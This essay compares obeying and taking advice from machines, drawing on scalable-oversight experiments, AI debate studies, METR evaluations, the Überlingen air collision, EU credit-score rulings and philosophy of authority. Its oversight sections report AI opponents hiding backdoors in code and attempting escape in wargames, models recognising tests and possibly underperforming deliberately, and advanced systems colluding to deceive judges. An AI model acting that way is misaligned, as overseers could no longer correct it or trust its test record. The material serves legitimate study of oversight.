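Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between two AI models. An opponent tries to get away with something, and an overseer tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

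1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer that trails by 200 points should win 24 percent of the time, and one that trails by 400 should win 9 percent.

Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On that scale, a 400-point gap means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 percent of the time. The researchers fitted lines to the plots to estimate how often oversight would succeed across such a gap.

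| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one secret killer in the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best of the games. However, a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

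These percentages are extrapolations. The models' Chatbot Arena scores spanned only 274 points, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points stronger. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, and the opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be.

A stronger opponent was not always harder to oversee. In Debate and Wargames, opponents gained little from greater general ability, while overseers gained more. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more than overseers because the stronger models, being better programmers, more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect.

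Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, and the table assumes the best number of links for each game. Suppose the overseer trails by 500 points in general ability and 300 points in the game, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Their formula gives the overseer a 15 percent chance of success. If it first oversees a system halfway up, and that system then oversees the strongest one, each step has a 43 percent chance. Both steps have to succeed, so the whole chain has an 18 percent chance. A third step lowers it to 16 percent. The chain works only if the halfway system becomes trustworthy once the overseer has won.

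### People who judge a debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, hoping it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of the benefit probably came from the quotations. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly. In other experiments, strong models trained on answers from weaker ones sometimes became more accurate than their teachers. This is useful for building a strong model, but it doesn't give the teacher a way to identify which of the student's answers are right.

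In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on subjects they knew little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

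The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, possibly the false one, and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Debate therefore moved people away from false beliefs better than a lone advocate did, but the judges were still not very accurate afterwards. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges ended with the right answer. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about one time in eleven.

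The judges had some sense of when they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with others who read the debate as members of a group, and 61.3 percent of the pool were right after the debate. Among the 28 percent who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, three quarters were right. Small groups also did better than individuals. When they voted, with confident members' votes counting for more, they were right 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve people's answers.

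### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates in front of AI judges weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate clearly helped only one of the five commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the drop could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

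When panels of AI judges made up of copies of a single model discussed an answer, a lone judge with the right view gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong view corrected it 18 percent of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel had three different models.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems, whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of it acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The last column of the table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score compared with hearing only the proposer. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

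| Problems | Strong model, share solved alone | Judge, share solved alone | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

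The gain of 14 points for the Qwen3.5-35B judge shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The two small changes could easily be chance.

The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results. Among the code pairings, debate helped where the difference was 8.5 points but had no effect where it was 13.2. Based on only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the pairings where debate failed, and the judges in those pairings did much less checking once they had heard a critic.

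Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. A single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

This supports Hurd's preference for treating a better judge's word as advice, at least when the adviser is a critic. A critic can point to an input that makes a program fail, and a judge who could not have found that input can still run the program on it. A judge who repeats the critic's verdict without testing the input learns nothing from it. But the critics whose judges stopped checking were no better than those judges at spotting errors, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a judge deferred to an excellent critic.

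Weak judges may also do better if the strong systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step before a judge decided. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by an average of 6.3 percent but lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. These figures come from a single pair of models. As with the doctors, there is also a risk of shared error, since two models that make the same mistake will agree on the wrong answer.

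### When the tests run out

People who cannot check an AI's answer to their own question may still look at its record on test questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

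In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has few tasks that long. METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could cut the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60 percent.

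Even a perfect record on a small number of long tasks is limited evidence of reliability. A model that fails 9 percent of long tasks will still pass 31 out of 31 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 tasks. If each took a person one working week, timing one person on each would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work.

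METR doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99 percent of the time, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Testers can therefore establish high reliability most easily on short tasks, like someone who tests Hurd's calculator on easy sums. Anyone relying on the model for a month-long project would have to assume that its reliability carries over to longer work.

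Adding longer tasks would not solve the whole problem, because METR also chooses tasks that a program can score. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases such tests towards problems that are more clear-cut than real work. METR has found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A record in one field also does not transfer easily to another. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software and research.

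For a bookkeeper to trust her calculator by sampling its answers, she would have to check a fair sample of hard sums. A record built from tasks that a program can score covers only cases that are easy to check, so it provides the least evidence about the cases where people most need to rely on a record.

### Advisers that recognise a test

Hurd thinks a good adviser needs proper motivation as well as capacity. The evidence about an AI system's motivation comes largely from its behavior in tests, and that evidence is weaker if the system behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

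OpenAI says on its safety research blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, says that newer models are better at noticing artificial details, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next. Such a test may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use.

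According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an OpenAI study found that a safety test underestimated its models' good behavior. Researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in the test and in similar real uses of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

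The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models are a small sample. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI could still use the test to compare them.

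Anthropic's reports raise the more worrying possibility that models behave better in tests than in use. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari writes that, according to the company's 2026 Risk Report, models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe and might deliberately underperform in them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

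Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which one recent Anthropic model took improper shortcuts much less often when its instructions described the task as a benchmark, while its predecessor hardly changed. peralice calls the result very tentative. A study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models' behavior changed little when the models said they were being tested. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

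Researchers can sometimes detect that a model recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical tool that read internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in each of six models. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it.

A change in behavior under test doesn't prove a bad motive. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. A person might likewise drive recklessly in a simulator and carefully on the road.

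A track record can be much weaker evidence of reliability if an AI recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an AI is either always right, or right on every test it recognises and wrong on 40 percent of everything else. If it recognises no tests, ten correct answers in a row multiply the odds that it is always right by about 165, as they did for the bookkeeper's calculator. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, an unreliable AI passes each test with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Ten correct answers then multiply the odds by only about 2.3, and it takes about 61 to reach 165. If it recognises every test, passing them is no evidence that it is always right.

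Debate might make up for bad motives, as Hurd thinks an adversarial trial can, but only if the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues assume they do, but acknowledge that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

### Which mistakes people cannot find today

The argument about Hurd's dilemma assumes that a source is usually better than the people it directs and that they cannot identify its mistakes. How far this is true today depends on the task.

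The paradox is weakest where a machine can check the result. A proof checker finds invalid steps regardless of who wrote them, and programmers can run tests on a program. Neither method catches everything. In Backdoor Code, for example, every successful hidden fault had to pass the program's ordinary tests. Engels and colleagues say that these faults were often obvious to human readers, but that real attacks can spread across many files and are harder to see.

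Many people already can't reliably check AI answers to factual questions outside their field. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were only a little better than chance after hearing both sides. Specialists could answer those questions, so the gap is as much between laypeople and experts as between people and AI. Laypeople can close much of it by asking a specialist, as long as they can tell who the specialists are. In medicine, doctors can partly check AI. They catch some of its mistakes but often reject its correct answers too.

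There is too little evidence to say whether weaker judges can oversee stronger systems on long technical projects. METR's warning is about its own ability to measure success on such tasks, and people who work on a particular project may still be able to find the mistakes in it. By November 2026 METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, but in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

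For work that depends on judgment, the idea that AI surpasses its human checkers is still a projection. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In these cases people could see the mistakes because their own judgment was better. If a later model becomes better than METR's researchers at designing tests, their low opinion of its designs will no longer be good evidence that the designs are bad.

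## Collision alerts and credit scores: advice that works like a command

Doctors in the medical trials and judges in the oversight experiments could reject a machine's answer. Airline pilots, however, must follow the "advisories" their collision warning system issues. Lenders are free to ignore the credit scores they buy but seldom do. In both cases advice works much like a command, which raises the question of what people are obeying when they follow a machine's advice.

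### How two aircraft get matching instructions

Most airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which applies fixed rules to radio signals rather than learning from data as modern AI does. Its computer queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their altitude, and estimates how soon each will come closest. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, describes two stages of warning. A traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, tells the crew to look out for another aircraft. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory, typically with 15 to 35 seconds left, tells the pilots to change or limit their rate of climb or descent.

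The word "advisory" matches the equipment's official purpose. The *Text of Proposed Amendment to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, defines such a system as one that exists "to provide advice to the pilot".

If two aircraft with the system are on a collision course, they should not both climb. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, explains that their computers coordinate over a radio link so that when one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. The difference between the aircraft that determines which one climbs can be very small, as it was over the German town of Überlingen in 2002.

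### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles, both at about 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders, the radio traffic and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS).

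One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, and a faulty telephone system kept him from calling its destination airport. By the time he noticed the conflict, the two aircraft were too close for him to maintain the required separation.

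| Seconds before collision | TCAS in the Tupolev | TCAS in the Boeing | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | "Climb, climb" | "Descend, descend" | |
| 29 | | | Controller repeats the order |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | | | Boeing crew report a TCAS descent |
| 8 | "Increase climb" | | |

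The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev. The software avoids sending aircraft across each other's paths, so it directed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

The Tupolev's captain, an instructor, had already told the pilot at the controls to descend when the advisory to climb came. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out the contradiction. "He is guiding us down," the captain replied, meaning the controller. The copilot asked whether they should descend before the controller's second order cut the discussion short. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

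The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory and descended too. The controller had turned back to the Airbus because he thought he had solved the problem, so he didn't hear their report. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

TCAS could reverse an advisory during an encounter, but only under strict conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two descending aircraft never met those conditions. A later version of the software has better reversal rules.

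The investigators named two immediate causes, the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the advisory. They also blamed the rules. ICAO's procedures at the time left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a conflict. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed "climb, climb" as a recommendation, although elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The BFU found it understandable that the captain thought his decision was correct.

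The investigators objected to the freedom the rules had left him. They wrote that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". At night and at high altitude, people can hardly judge another aircraft's height or distance by eye. The two aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, and a change in the other aircraft's apparent size becomes noticeable only in the last few seconds.

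### What pilots must do now

Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew has reported an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. If the crew have left their assigned course to follow the advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping them apart from the other aircraft. A controller may not know about an advisory until the crew report it, as at Überlingen, but EUROCONTROL warns that pilots may think a controller who contradicts one knows about it and has found a better solution.

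The rule works much like one of Raz's exclusionary reasons. It bars pilots from acting on a controller's order, or on their own opinion that the advisory is unnecessary. It applies even if they believe they can see the other aircraft, since they may be looking at the wrong one. But it doesn't exclude warnings about the ground, wind shear or a stall, which take priority over the advisory.

Many advisories are unnecessary. In Europe, more than two thirds come before the aircraft have breached the normal separation distance. Some come because an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned level, and the software has no data showing that it is about to level off there. Pilots often consider such advisories a nuisance, but according to the guide, only later analysis of the data can reliably show which ones were.

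Pilots should follow collision advisories anyway because wrongly ignoring one is much worse than wrongly following one. Suppose it is a thousand times as bad. A pilot should then ignore an advisory only if he is more than 99.9 percent sure that it is unnecessary. When one kind of mistake is so much worse than the other, it is better to minimise expected harm than the number of mistakes.

Despite the rule, many responses are poor. EUROCONTROL studied radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that pilots were following 55 percent of initial advisories correctly after eight seconds. In the other cases, some pilots responded too weakly or too strongly, some went the wrong way, and some did not respond, so the remaining 45 percent can't all be counted as disobedience. The study left out very short advisories and those that required no change.

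Pilots also get little practice with resolution advisories. Airline data show roughly one for every 3,000 flights on short and medium routes. None of the Tupolev's pilots had ever received one, according to their airline, and they had not trained for one in a simulator.

Engineers can partly compensate for pilots' poor responses to alerts. In European simulations, the added safety benefit of a newer system, ACAS Xa, over TCAS was 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed their advisories and about 47 percent when one pilot didn't.

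### A reason that the instruction creates

A resolution advisory gives the crew evidence that a collision is likely and shows which way they can go to avoid it. If it did nothing more, a pilot who followed it would be taking expert advice, as Hurd recommends.

But the advisory also gives the crew information about the other aircraft. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and will pass safely if one climbs and the other descends, no matter which. Before the advisories, neither crew has a reason to prefer climbing to descending. Once the systems have told one crew to climb and the other to descend, the first crew has a strong reason to climb, because the other aircraft is probably about to descend. If the systems had chosen the opposite directions, that crew would have had an equally strong reason to descend.

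Within the limits of what is safe, this gives the crews a content-independent reason to follow the instructions. The instructions also aren't redundant, contrary to Hurd's dilemma, because the crews had no particular act they ought to do until the instructions specified one.

The other half of the dilemma, that a mistaken directive cannot bind, is also somewhat weaker here. Suppose the software picks the worse of two workable pairs of directions, perhaps one needing larger manoeuvres. Once both crews have their instructions, each still does best to comply, because the other is probably complying. This doesn't hold if the instruction sends an aircraft towards a mountain, which is why ground warnings take priority.

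Tadros, who compared orders to a shout that startles a child into the sea, would say that the advisories merely change the facts. On this view, the Tupolev's crew ought to have climbed because the Boeing was about to descend, not because a machine told them to, and they would have had the same reason if they had learned of the descent by radio.

This is right about a crew who fully understand the system and have time to think. They could treat "climb" as information about the other aircraft and reason their way to the correct conclusion. The investigators suggest that the Tupolev's captain may not have known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft a complementary instruction. Without that knowledge, he would have seen conflicting advice from a machine and a person, and he followed the person's.

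But the news is useful only if the other crew can be expected to follow their own instruction. If every crew treated its advisory as evidence to weigh against the controller's words and the view from the window, two careful crews could reach different conclusions and collide. A rule that requires everyone to follow the advisory gives each crew reason to rely on the other. The manager's order to the bookkeeper didn't serve this purpose, because nobody else's actions depended on how she treated it.

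However, both aircraft received a resolution advisory in only 170 of the 1,072 encounters in EUROCONTROL's radar data, or 16 percent. Sometimes the other aircraft had no TCAS, or the angle of approach meant that only one needed to act. When only one aircraft receives an advisory, the advisory is closer to pure evidence. But pilots can't tell from an advisory whether the other crew has received one, so a pilot who moves against it always risks meeting an aircraft whose crew is following its own.

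### Scores that lenders could ignore

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, uses people's financial records to estimate how likely they are to repay their debts, and sells the resulting scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what it knew about her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

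This mattered because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies can make such decisions only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. If SCHUFA merely helped lenders decide, the restriction would not apply to the score.

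The EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023 (*SCHUFA Holding*, C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

The Court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against the agency, and the lender would have a duty to explain the score but might not know how the agency had calculated it.

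Under this test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. The same score could be a decision if the bank refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, but only information if the bank reads each application closely. SCHUFA may not know how a particular bank uses its scores.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed that some of this was a trade secret, it had to give the material to the data protection authority or a court,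 which would weigh the competing interests.

An explanation like this would help an applicant find a clear mistake, such as a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name. But she couldn't learn from it whether the score predicts well for people whose data are correct. If the score implies a 70 percent chance that she will repay, whether she repays or defaults won't prove it right or wrong.

Lenders have trouble checking too. If a bank refuses a hundred applicants who each have a 70 percent chance of repaying, about 70 of them would have repaid, but the bank never sees this. It can measure only how well the score predicts repayment among the people it accepted. It could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants below its cut-off and see how many repay, as the bookkeeper tested some of the long sums. That would cost money, and a bank that never does it may keep trusting a cut-off that turns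 away good customers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal didn't define when a score counts as a decision, so it left the Court's "draws strongly" test in place.

### The power to override

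Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. Those people must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring.

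Article 14 protects the ability to override, which lenders already have. A loan officer who can change the outcome with a click may still never do it, especially if she has to justify each exception and nobody questions a refusal. More overrides would not necessarily be better, as the doctors showed. She needs a way to find out which of her exceptions turned out well.

The Tupolev's pilots were also able to go against the advisory. They flew the aircraft by hand after the advisory and could move it in either direction. The current rule forbids pilots to go against an advisory but leaves them able to do so, in case following it would endanger the aircraft.

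### Who is obeying what

How people act when they have evidence against the machine's answer helps distinguish obedience from reliance. A pilot must follow a collision advisory even if he thinks he can see that it is unnecessary. If he follows it because the rules require it, he is obeying. A loan officer who knows that an applicant has just inherited a house may approve the loan despite a poor credit score. If she refuses out of habit or caution, she is relying on the score too heavily, but she isn't obeying it, because the score isn't meant to settle what she must do.

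The loan officer may be obeying her employer, however. If the bank forbids loans below a certain score, that prohibition is a directive, and the score only determines when it applies. The bank relies on the agency's score as evidence and could drop the cut-off at any time.

Pilots are in a similar position with TCAS. Clearer ICAO procedures would have changed what the Tupolev's captain was required to do when he heard the advisory, without changing its accuracy. The people who wrote the rule make the advisory binding, and the machine fills in "climb" or "descend". On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can carry out the advisory, so nobody needs to obey it in that moment.

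Unlike banks, the rule makers for collision alerts have to rely on a machine. No human authority could tell two crews which way to go in the few seconds available, as the Zurich controller's attempt showed. A bank could replace its score with a committee and lose only time and perhaps some accuracy. It would also have much the same reason to use the score if no other bank did, while a pilot's reason to climb depends heavily on what the other crew will do.

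An applicant who is refused a loan is subject to power, as the philosopher Seth Lazar describes it, even though she isn't obeying anyone. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) gives that name to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by shaping what they can know, what they can have and what their options are. Lending decisions are one of his examples. He thinks the power normally belongs to whoever effectively controls the system, but a system may come to exercise power itself if it learns its own rules and acts too fast and too widely for anyone to control.

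A credit score has power over an applicant without requiring her to obey anyone. It changes what she can buy, and she cannot escape it by deciding that the agency's judgment is poor. She has reason to ask whether the lender and the agency can justify their treatment of her, so an explanation and a right to contest the result are worth more to her than a loan officer's unused power to override the score.

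## The adviser who is never wrong: obeying compared with taking advice

Obeying a machine and taking its advice can lead pilots and loan officers to act differently, because they sometimes have evidence that the machine is wrong. If a machine were never wrong, any such evidence would be misleading, and people who obeyed it might act exactly like people who took its advice.

### A thousand decisions

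Suppose a shopkeeper has to decide whether to stock each of 1,000 products. She is right 75 percent of the time on 900 of them, and 95 percent of the time on the other 100, which are of a kind she has sold for years. An adviser gives her a yes or a no on every product and is right 90 percent of the time in both groups.

If she treats the adviser's word as an order, she follows it 1,000 times and gets 900 decisions right. If she treats it as evidence, she still follows it on the 900 unfamiliar products, because the adviser is the better judge of each of them. On the 100 familiar products she is the better judge, so she keeps to her own opinion when they disagree. On average, she is right and the adviser wrong about 9.5 of these products, and the adviser is right and she is wrong about 4.5. She therefore departs from the advice about 14 times and gets 905 decisions right.

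| Adviser's accuracy | Right if she obeys | Right if she weighs the advice | Departures from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 815 | 23 |
| 90% | 900 | 905 | 14 |
| 94% | 940 | 941 | about 10 |
| 96% | 960 | 960 | 0 |
| 99% | 990 | 990 | 0 |

Once the adviser's accuracy passes 95 percent, obeying it and weighing its advice lead to the same act every time, even though it is still wrong about dozens of products. For this to happen, the adviser only has to be a better judge than she is of the products she knows best. Nobody watching the shop could then tell whether she was obeying the adviser or weighing its advice.

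The example assumes that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that her errors are independent of the adviser's, and that she knows how accurate they both are and which products are the familiar ones. It also assumes that no single case stands out. If she has just heard that a manufacturer went bankrupt, she may be 99 percent sure that she shouldn't stock its kettles. An adviser that has been right 96 percent of the time but hasn't heard the news is then a worse judge of the kettles than she is.

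How bad each mistake would be also matters. Suppose the adviser only predicts whether a product will sell, and wrongly accepting one would ruin her while wrongly refusing one would lose her a few sales. Then she should sometimes refuse a product even when the adviser says it will sell and is 99 percent likely to be right. An adviser on what she should do would have allowed for that.

Yes-or-no decisions also leave out the option of waiting. Suppose the adviser is right 99 percent of the time and contradicts her about a familiar product, which should happen about six times in a hundred. Weighing its advice against her own opinion, she should be only 84 percent sure that the adviser is right. She will follow it if she has to decide today, but if she can cheaply order a trial batch first, she probably should. Someone under orders to stock the product would stock it without a trial. This difference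 shrinks as the adviser improves, and it disappears only when she knows that the adviser is never wrong. She might still wonder whether she has misread a message or somebody has forged it, but a person under orders has the same worries about an order.

The obedient shopkeeper obeys more than Raz requires, because he would not extend the adviser's authority to the familiar products. A shopkeeper who accepted his theory would therefore depart from the 90 percent adviser about 14 times, as the shopkeeper who weighs its advice does. She could do this only because she can mark off the familiar products beforehand, which she couldn't have done with the kettles.

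### Advice that nobody can contest

Hurd addressed a version of the never-wrong adviser because it threatened her view that laws have theoretical authority at most. If advice excluded the hearer's other reasons for belief, as commands claim to exclude reasons for action, her nine-step argument would also apply to advice, and it would be irrational to believe anything because an adviser said it.

Hurd's hardest case is advice that is "uncontested and uncontestable". A physician tells a patient who knows no medicine that only a particular diet will save his life. The advice is uncontested because the patient has no other evidence, and uncontestable because the physician is much better placed to judge. Hurd grants that such advice appears to rule out any further thought about the diet's merits.

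She answers that the patient stops deliberating for the same reason that people stop looking for any kind of evidence. Once their evidence is good enough, compared with anything they might still find, they reasonably stop. Someone who has watched a bumblebee fly doesn't need to keep considering whether bumblebees can fly, even though the sight of the bee was only evidence. On this account, advice can end deliberation without giving anyone a reason to set other reasons aside.

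The patient and a person under orders might still respond differently to learning of a mistake. If the patient learns that the physician mixed up his file with somebody else's, the advice no longer gives him a reason to act. A clerk who learns that her manager misread a report before giving an order may think that she should carry out the order until he withdraws it. An adviser who is never wrong makes no such mistakes, so this difference never appears in what people do, though they would still respond differently if they learned of one.

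Hurd also discusses a subtler argument, which she adapts from the legal philosopher Donald Regan, that advice excludes other evidence. An attorney tells a client that two witnesses should sign her will. The client has already read this in law books and heard it from friends. If the attorney's opinion sums up all such sources, the client would count the same evidence twice by adding it to them, so she has to let it replace them. Hurd replies that pieces of evidence can bear on the same question without summing each other up. A thermometer reading, ice on a lake and a forecast are all evidence that the day is cold, and people may consider them together.

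The reply is too quick, since people learn very little about the temperature from the ice once they have an accurate reading. How much further evidence adds depends on whether the adviser has already taken it into account. If the attorney knows the law books thoroughly, they add almost nothing to his opinion, and nothing the shopkeeper knows could add to the opinion of an adviser that is never wrong. But this concerns only how much her evidence is worth, and nobody has to forbid her to use it, so Hurd's conclusion still holds.

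Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". Advice leaves the decision with the hearer, but when the advice is uncontestable, any decision to reject it is a mistake.

### Matters that people should settle for themselves

Raz describes the problem of authority as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Reliability is a large part of his answer, but his independence condition limits it. A young woman's adviser might know better than she does whom she should marry, but on Raz's view this wouldn't give the adviser authority over her choice if choosing for herself matters more than choosing well.

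The condition that people make certain choices themselves doesn't obviously separate obeying from taking advice. If a woman marries a man because a never-wrong adviser named him, she hasn't made the choice herself, whether she treats the adviser's word as an order or as evidence. She could still make the choice herself if she asked the adviser narrower questions, such as whether the man will want to live abroad. Someone who only issues orders can't help her this way.

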